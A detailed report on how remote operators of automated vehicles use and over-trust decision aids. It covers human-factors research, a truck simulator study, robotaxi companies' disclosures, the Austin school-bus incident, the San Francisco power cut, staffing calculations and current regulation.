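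More helpful cues can do more harm when they are wrong. In a visual search experiment with augmented-reality cues, arrows and small maps that showed where to look helped people more than a picture of the object they were looking for. But when the cues were wrong, people more often followed the arrows and maps without examining the images carefully. This finding is directly relevant to boxes drawn around hazards in a remote operator's camera picture, which also show the operator where to look.

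In a widely cited 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove complacency. They found complacency mainly when people had several tasks competing for their attention, so an operator who handles one request at a time may be less prone to it than one with four requests waiting.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

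Human-factors researchers often say that the more an automated system does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The main evidence for it is a meta-analysis that three of them published with another colleague in 2014.

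The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the system did more within a stage of the task or took over a later stage, such as choosing an action. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation | Reported p (one-tailed) | Two-sided p |
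|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | .51 | .0005 | .001 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −.34 | .031 | .062 |
| Subjective workload | −.24 | .056 | .112 |
| Situation awareness | −.29 | .049 | .098 |

The benefit during normal work is well supported. The drawbacks are less certain than the popularity of the lumberjack analogy suggests, because none of them would be significant at the usual .05 level in a two-sided test. One-sided tests are defensible here, since the researchers had predicted the direction of each effect. Another limitation is that the ranking method ignores effect sizes and treats every non-significant difference as a tie.

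The finding most relevant to remote operators comes from six experiments that compared automation that only interprets information with automation that goes on to choose an action. The move from the first kind to the second had a correlation of −.90 with performance after a breakdown. The researchers therefore suggest keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where breakdowns are a serious concern. By that reasoning, losing a display that outlines a van is less dangerous than losing software that proposes a way round it. However, the correlations for individual experiments suggest that the −.90 is based on only two of them, both by the same three researchers.

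A breakdown is also different from wrong advice. The performance figure in the meta-analysis comes from cases where the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. An operator whose planner returns no routes is in that position and knows it, but one looking at three bad routes may not know that anything has failed. The meta-analysis has no separate figure for following wrong advice because it counted this error as a sign of poor situation awareness, along with answers to questions about the scene.

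Studies of drones are the closest match to remote operation, because drone operators also direct vehicles they can see only through a screen, but their results fit the general pattern poorly. Of the 16 studies in the meta-analysis, only Calhoun, Draper and Ruff's 2009 study of a drone routing task was coded as showing worse normal performance with more automation. Cummings and Mitchell (2007), who studied how one person schedules work for several drones, found no clear effect on performance or situation awareness. Two studies are too few to show that drones are an exception, but they show that automating more of a multi-vehicle job does not reliably improve even routine work.

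### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack model with expert operators who performed realistic control tasks in a full-scale nuclear simulator, and found no trade-off.

Wickens, Onnasch and their co-authors accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. But they argue that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test, and ask for its conclusions to be toned down. Failing to detect an effect is weaker evidence than showing that the effect is absent or very small, and studies of experts are usually small because experts are hard to recruit. A later commentary therefore recommends Bayesian statistics, which can indicate how strongly data favour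 the absence of an effect.

In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more broadly that researchers can use experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, and they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They would rather study particular workplaces and draw design principles from them. On this view, a remote-operation company should study its aids in its own control room, because a general correlation would not predict what its operators will do.

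The dispute has had few independent tests. *Human Factors*, the journal that published both the meta-analysis and the nuclear experiment, rarely publishes replications. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* (2025) found that 8.59% of the studies it examined had replication as an explicit aim, and about three-quarters of those replications shared an author with the original study.

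### What may carry over to road vehicles

People check an aid less when it is reliable. This seems likely to hold for remote operators too, because the effect appears in many tasks and nothing about remote operation would prevent it. The size of the effect is less certain, because the conditions of remote operation differ from those of the other tasks in at least three ways.

An operator helping a stationary vehicle usually has time to check the aid's advice. Laboratory participants often have to keep a cursor on a target while using the aid, which leaves them less attention for it. Overtrust might therefore be lower in remote assistance than in the laboratory when requests are few, and rise when several vehicles need help at once.

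Checking an aid's advice is also harder for a remote operator, because the camera picture may be blurred or delayed. An aid that repeats the vehicle's mistakes will be wrong most often in the scenes that operators see.

Even research on ordinary drivers gives no firm basis for prediction. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. In some studies, partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while in others workload was similar to that of manual driving. Since findings vary this much for people in the car, figures from a cockpit or a chemical plant may not apply to a remote operator at a desk.

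Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, take methods for analysing human error from the nuclear, oil and gas, and maritime industries and list factors that might affect a remote operator and a driving system working together. These include training, the number of vehicles per operator, latency and the operator's sense of responsibility. They also consider an automated advisory for the operator and argue that trust in the system will depend partly on how well designers have set its alarms and its time limits for intervening. The paper provides a framework for studying errors but no experiment to show how large any of the effects are.

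### Ten trucks in a simulator

The most direct evidence of how such errors might arise in remote operation comes from *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Swedish truck maker Scania and the research institute RISE. Fifteen Scania employees, 11 of whom worked in research and development on automated or remotely operated vehicles, each handled ten simulated automated trucks travelling between two freight hubs. They had to keep the trucks evenly spaced and respond to alerts, and they switched to a second desk with a steering wheel when a truck needed remote driving.

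| Event | What the system did | What the participant had to do |
|---|---|---|
| A bathtub blocking part of the road | Showed a route round it that crossed the side line | Accept or decline the route |
| A puddle the sensors could not interpret | Asked for a remote driver | Drive through it and hand back control |
| A faulty sensor | Slowed the truck to 30 kilometres an hour and sent an alert | Order a safe stop |
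| A loading dock | Stopped the truck and asked for help | Drive to the right bay |
| Roadworks | Showed the delay in the vehicle list, without an alert | Nothing |

Participants rated their workload as low for the bathtub and the puddle and slightly higher for the roadworks and the loading dock, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers point out that the system gave clearer guidance in the events people found easier. But the events also differed in other ways. At the loading dock, for example, participants had to steer a truck through a tight space with a narrow field of view.

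The ratings varied widely between participants, and the interviews suggest why. Some found the work demanding because they had to act without enough information. Others found it easy because they accepted the system's suggestions without much concern about whether they were right, which the researchers describe as possible over-reliance.

One participant felt that trusting the system was the only way to resolve a situation, although they would have liked more information first. This differs from complacency because the participant knew a check was needed but had no way to make it, so a warning to be more careful would not have helped. Participants also asked who would be responsible if they hit something the display had not shown properly.

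Several participants also missed alerts, even though each one appeared at the top of the screen with a red border and a sound. After a few seconds the alert disappeared from there but stayed in two lists. The participants wanted the system to rank alerts by priority so that they would know when to drop one task for another. The researchers concluded that operators should have to confirm each alert.

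Some participants mentioned boredom after a session of only an hour and a half. Several thought they could easily monitor ten trucks if nothing else was happening, but they worried about several trucks having problems at once. Switching between monitoring, assisting and driving was easier than the researchers had expected.

The study identifies plausible errors but cannot show how often an aid causes them, because none of the scripted events included a wrong suggestion and every participant used the aids. Participants had about 15 minutes of training, and as Scania employees they may have trusted the company's technology more than outsiders would. They also asked for more recommendations from the system, even though some of them were not checking the ones it already gave.

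A search found no remote-operation experiments that deliberately varied how often an aid was right. The Coventry experiment comes closest. It withheld an expected alert and found that people intervened more, but it did not compare aids of different reliability. Correa-Jullian and colleagues call research on how people and driving systems work together "still incipient", particularly in remote operation.

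The missing experiment, on how often operators approve a bad route, would not be simple to run. If routes are right 99% of the time, a participant who handles 30 requests will probably never see a wrong one. Researchers could instead give every participant a long run of good routes and then a bad one. With 100 participants, that would measure the share who approve the bad route to within about ten percentage points.

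### What might reduce these errors

Designers have proposed several remedies. Evaluations should test how each one affects decisions both when the advice is right and when it is wrong, because making operators more suspicious can lead them to reject correct advice.

An operator who decides correctly 97% of the time with correct advice and 45% of the time with wrong advice, using an aid that is right 95% of the time, makes about 56 errors per 1,000 requests. Suppose a remedy raises accuracy with wrong advice to 65% but lowers accuracy with correct advice to 92%, because the operator now rejects some good routes. Errors would rise to about 94 per 1,000 requests. But if an error made with wrong advice costs ten times as much as any other, the total cost would fall from about 304 to 251. A company therefore has to estimate the costs of both kinds of error before it can decide whether the remedy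 is worthwhile.

**Showing confidence.** An aid can show how sure it is of each suggestion, so that the operator checks the doubtful ones more carefully. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people judged which of two states was present, with an aid that gave its own judgement and an estimate of certainty on every trial. The aid was sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if it were unbiased and both states were equally common. Yet people who used it performed poorly, close to the least efficient of the models the researchers compared, and a person with the aid was much less efficient than two people working together.

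In that study, people made too little use of a good aid, even though it displayed a confidence estimate. Designers who think only about overtrust could make such underuse worse. The result does not show that confidence displays are useless, because every participant saw the estimate.

A simpler measure is to tell people how reliable the aid is in general. Schuler found that participants who received this information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who did not. That could help new operators, but they still would not know which suggestions are wrong. A confidence figure for each suggestion would help them identify the wrong ones, provided that the software is less confident when it is mistaken. But a planner that has failed to detect an open cellar hatch may be highly confident that the pavement is clear.

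The NASA presentation argues for transparency, which means letting people see what the automation is doing and why. It suggests that this could improve their response to failures without reducing the benefits of automation. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that clearer displays reduced the harm from failures, but it described its studies as too few to rule this out.

Remote operators also need time to read explanations. In Graf's experiment, a display that explained why the vehicle had stopped improved understanding but doubled the time before people felt ready to take control. A short reason that identifies what the operator should check is probably more useful than a full account of the planner's reasoning. For example, "Pavement route, assumes surface is clear" would at least direct attention to the pavement.

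**Asking for the operator's judgement first.** The operator could say whether the way is clear, or choose left, right or wait, before the screen shows the suggestion. This might help because people remember and understand a situation better when they produce an answer themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. The 2014 meta-analysis used this effect to explain why people cope better with failures when they still choose the actions.

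There seems to be no direct test of requiring remote operators to record their own answer before seeing the aid's suggestion. This step should add little time on short routes, because participants in Karlsruhe seem to have spent most of their time understanding the scene, which they would have to do anyway. Operators in a hurry might click any answer just to see the suggestion. A company could also compare the recorded answers with the final decisions to estimate how much its aid improves accuracy and how often operators abandon a correct answer after seeing its suggestion.

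According to the NASA presentation, people respond particularly poorly to a first failure because they do not expect it at all. Training with planned failures can ensure that the first one happens in a simulator. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that exposing people to automation failures in training affected how they later worked with the automation. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used such training, however, so the meta-analysis offers no evidence on whether it would shrink the trade-off.

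One day of training is unlikely to be enough. An operator who receives 40 suggestions a shift from an aid that is right 99.9% of the time will see a wrong one about once in 25 shifts. A company could add wrong suggestions during normal work and block any approval of them before it reached a vehicle. If it added too many, operators might come to think the aid is less reliable than it is. These tests would also measure individual performance only roughly, because an operator who catches all 20 added errors could still approve up to about 14% of wrong suggestions in the long run.

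None of these measures helps much when an operator is bored or half asleep. The Swedish traffic-safety centre SAFER examined whether systems that detect tired or distracted drivers could also monitor remote operators. SAFER's *Final Report* on the project (2025), which is based on four workshops and no performance test, concludes that they could be adapted. It also notes that current systems cannot distinguish harmful behaviour from things people do deliberately to stay focused. Software might therefore report an operator as distracted for getting up to stretch between requests.

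## What commercial services and their incidents show

Commercial services have trained operators, real vehicles and unscripted requests, which the simulator studies lack. They also record what their operators decide, but publish very little of this data. The public evidence is mainly the companies' descriptions of their services, a US senator's inquiry, and official accounts of two occasions when remote assistance failed.

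### What Waymo discloses

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, calls its remote operators agents. *Fleet response* (2024) explains that a Waymo vehicle facing an ambiguous situation sends an agent a question, such as which lane an unusual arrangement of cones is meant to close. The agent can watch live video from the outside cameras, see a three-dimensional drawing of what the vehicle perceives, and rewind the recording. In harder cases, the agent can tell the vehicle to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to consider.

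Rewinding shows the agent some of what happened before they joined, and the drawing can reveal an object that the vehicle has misread. Waymo does not report whether either tool makes agents faster or more accurate.

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026 that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. The agents do not watch vehicles continuously. Software matches each request with an available agent certified for that type of request, and the agent then returns to a general pool. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. The vehicle can reject the advice, and Waymo says that vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Waymo published the same staffing figures that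 day in *Advice, not control* (2026).

Waymo has about 43 vehicles per agent. This figure is not comparable to the five vehicles that suited participants in the Coventry experiment, because those participants were monitoring their vehicles and Waymo's agents are not.

The figures give an upper limit on how much human help the service uses. Seventy agents working nonstop would provide 705,600 minutes of work a week. Waymo reports more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so agents spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes per trip. The true average must be lower, since agents have idle time and some deal with collisions and towing.

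### What other companies disclose

Markey put the same questions to six other companies. Their replies describe several kinds of help.

| Company | What the operator receives | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | Driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour | Approve a choice or suggest one |
| Motional | The context of the stop and a proposed plan | Approve the plan or suggest another path |
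| Zoox | What the vehicle sees and hears, and what it intends to do | Assess the scene or suggest a path |
| Aurora (lorries) | A request in certain situations, such as an unusual road closure | Give information or advice |
| Tesla | A request assigned by software | Give advice, change the path or, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 miles an hour |

Nuro's reply is less specific and says that its staff give "limited, structured input".

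May Mobility and Motional already have remote operators approve proposals, which is the arrangement German law requires. In Motional's example, a vehicle stuck in a crowded pick-up area might change lanes twice to get past instead of waiting. Neither company compares its operators' decisions with those of people who received no proposal.

Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. The company attributes the fall to better lane changing and avoidance. But the share would also fall if the number of interactions about obstacles stayed the same while other interactions increased. For example, 90 interactions about obstacles would be 90% of a total of 100, but only 6% of a total of 1,500.

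The companies also describe how they assess their staff. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, while Motional measures successful completion and the time to connect and resolve a request. Tesla audits a random selection of cases. May Mobility looks for sessions that operators could have handled better and turns them into training simulations. Timing people can encourage them to check less. But Waymo also withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake, which gives agents a reason to be careful if mistakes are noticed.

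### A question about a school bus

The clearest public example of a remote operator giving a wrong answer comes from Austin, Texas. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a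 car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

The board has not explained the agent's answer or published what else was on the agent's screen, how long the agent looked or which answers were available. Its preliminary account gives no probable cause, and in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The board is examining other cases in which Waymo vehicles passed school buses in Austin, but the account describes an agent's answer only for this one. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a further case on 25 March.

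The exact wording of the prompt is valuable evidence because operators use it to decide what to look for. This prompt combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are on, so "No" could mean that the vehicle is a delivery van or that it is a school bus with its signals off. If there was no button for "can't tell", "No" could also mean that the picture was poor.

| Question | What the agent has to check | Main weakness |
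|---|---|---|
| "Is this a school bus with active signals?" (the actual prompt) | The type of vehicle and its signals together | "No" has several meanings |
| "Are any red lights flashing or stop arms out?" (invented) | The signals only | The agent may overlook a child crossing after the arms fold in |
| "Should the vehicle wait or pass?" (invented) | The whole scene and the traffic law | Takes longer, and the agent must know the local rules |

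The last version makes the consequence of the answer plain. An agent who answers "pass" knows the vehicle will move, whereas answering "No" to a question about signals can feel like labelling a picture.

A wrong "no" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because it can send the vehicle past children rather than keep it waiting behind a bus with its lights off. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm every "no". If each agent wrongly answered "no" once in 100 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. The real gain would be smaller because both agents would be looking at the same picture.

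An overall accuracy score could hide this problem. Suppose that only five in every 100 such prompts concern a bus with active signals. An agent who always answered "no" would be correct 95% of the time but miss all five of those buses. To catch this, a company must count wrong answers separately for buses with active signals and for everything else.

### Why the vehicle's own check did not help

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this assurance.

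The assurance is more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others. In its letter, Waymo cites a video in which a vehicle delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. The vehicle can detect the cyclist and check the route against its own sensor data. In Austin, the vehicle requested help with the bus's signals, presumably because it was uncertain about them, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. A vehicle could still stay stopped when its own estimate is uncertain and the stakes are high, but then asking the agent would be less useful.

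Markey's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had made the picture out of date. A missing US licence seems unlikely, because the board places the agent in Michigan and Waymo's agents with Philippine licences work in the Philippines. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres. A delay that short would hardly hide lights and stop arms that stayed active throughout the exchange, though the connection may have been slower than the median that morning.

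### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they may go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and that the resulting backlog delayed answers and added to congestion in some places.

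According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals failed from noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and agents took longer to answer. Some vehicles waited at junctions until they got a reply, and Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of the junction. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

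Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the state's definition of a "stoppage event", a stop of at least 120 seconds from which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Waymo says not all of the stops involved dark signals, since heavy traffic and other drivers also held vehicles up.

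KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) both give a higher number of robotaxis, more than 1,500. That figure may be the number of stops rather than vehicles, because many of the 829 vehicles must have stopped more than once.

The backlog also affected people outside the vehicles. KQED reports that one emergency dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also attributed the hotline's slow answers to the surge. SFCTA says that stalled vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

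Waymo's account shows that requests surged and agents could not keep up, but the company has not published how many requests arrived or how long agents spent on each.

### How many agents a surge keeps busy

The average number of agents at work on requests is

*B* = *λs*,

where *λ* is the number of requests per minute and *s* is the time an agent spends on each, in minutes. If 50 requests arrive each minute and each takes half a minute, 25 agents will be busy.

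Everything in the next table except the 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles is an assumption. All the vehicles are on the road, any agent can answer any request, and a request takes 30 seconds without a new aid and 20 seconds with one. About 800 vehicles are in the area of the power cut.

| Assumed case | Requests per minute | Agents needed at 30 seconds | Agents needed at 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
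| Ordinary hour: every vehicle asks once an hour | 50 | 25 | 17 |
| Power cut: 800 vehicles ask every 3 minutes, the rest once an hour | 303 | 152 | 101 |
| Same power cut, but the 800 vehicles know about it and ask every 15 minutes | 90 | 45 | 30 |

In an ordinary hour, the aid saves the work of about eight agents. In the power cut, it saves the work of about 50, but the company would still need 101 agents and has 70. By cutting the time per request from 30 seconds to 20, the aid lets 70 agents answer 210 requests a minute instead of 140, which raises the surge they can handle from 2.8 to 4.2 times the ordinary load.

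An aid can still shorten waiting when it cannot prevent a queue. Suppose each of the 800 vehicles drives for three minutes after an answer before it asks again, the others drive for an hour, and no vehicle sends another request while it waits. If *W* is the average number of minutes between a request and its answer, the queue settles when

800 / (3 + *W*) + 2,200 / (60 + *W*) = the number of requests agents can answer per minute.

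The wait, *W*, is about 4.5 minutes at 140 answers a minute. At 210, it is about 1.6 minutes, below California's 120-second threshold. Cutting handling time by a third would therefore cut the wait by almost two-thirds.

The bottom row of the table shows why preventing requests can help more than answering them faster. Waymo has chosen this approach and, according to its filing, can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives vehicles more context and reduces their requests about dark signals. An internal alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. However, a mistake in marking a region could affect hundreds of vehicles, while an agent's wrong answer usually affects one.

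A company can also reduce demand on its operators by taking vehicles off the road. Zoox says it tracks how busy its operators are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis, add staff or transfer work to another centre if needed. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged. An earlier alert might have let it act before the queue grew so long.

The benefit of a faster aid also depends on what the company does with the time saved. If it cut its staff from 70 to 47, those agents could answer 141 requests a minute at 20 seconds each, about as many as 70 could answer before. The service would cost less to run but would cope no better with a power cut.

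Faster answers are less valuable if agents achieve them by looking less carefully. At 50 requests a minute, agents would answer 72,000 a day. If the aid raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would give 72 more wrong answers a day. Most might concern minor matters such as a dirty seat, but a few could affect safety, such as answers about a school bus.

### Figures that companies keep private

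Waymo, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Zoox and Aurora all declined to tell Markey how often their operators help vehicles. Waymo calls the rate a trade secret and argues that people can learn little about its driving system from the raw number of requests, because vehicles resolve most of them without help. May Mobility says that companies count this help differently, so comparisons could be misleading.

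These are fair objections to publishing a single total, which would mix cleanliness checks with paths round roadworks, but weaker ones to publishing separate figures for each kind of request. Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, and that figure would have met part of Waymo's objection.

None of the seven replies gives an error rate for operators or compares their work with and without an aid. Motional states that remote assistance has not contributed to any crash or near miss, while Waymo withheld its incident records as confidential. Waymo also reports that its training and working practices complied with an industry guide in an audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which visited a remote assistance centre.

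Waymo could test an aid without a simulator. It already scores correctness and handling time, so it could give a new display to a random half of its agents and compare the two groups. It may have done this privately.

### What guidance and rules require

*Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (2025), also known as BSI Flex 1887, is a 60-page guide from the British Standards Institution (BSI), now in its second version. It covers people who monitor, assist or drive a vehicle remotely. According to BSI, its subjects are the selection, training and continuing competence of operators and the design of their workstations. The first version also gave advice on workstations suited to each role and on how people and automated systems work together.

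Coventry University (2024) says its researchers were technical authors of the first version, and it names Birrell and Bogg, who ran the experiment with the amber border. The document is only guidance, and BSI limits its scope to development testing and advanced trials before early deployment, so it does not cover a large commercial fleet.

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office. Companies set their own limits, including for delay, and the average one-way delays they reported ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey wants federal oversight. A voluntary guide from an industry consortium defines remote assistance and recommends training for it.

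California goes further by regulating the training of remote operators and requiring companies to report stoppage events. Waymo voluntarily published its total for the power cut but still claims confidentiality for the same data in its quarterly reports. Waymo also points out a weakness in the measure, since nobody can be certain without an expert review that a vehicle needed the help it received. A separate state law required companies to have a telephone line by 1 July 2026 on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. This addresses the dispatcher's 53-minute wait but does not reduce the time a vehicle waits for help at a junction where the traffic lights are out.

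Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes, and Zoox says its reports would state whether remote assistance played a part. The Austin vehicle did not crash, so an answer like that agent's could go unreported under a rule that covers only crashes. The bus had cameras on its stop arms, and the school district reported the incident.
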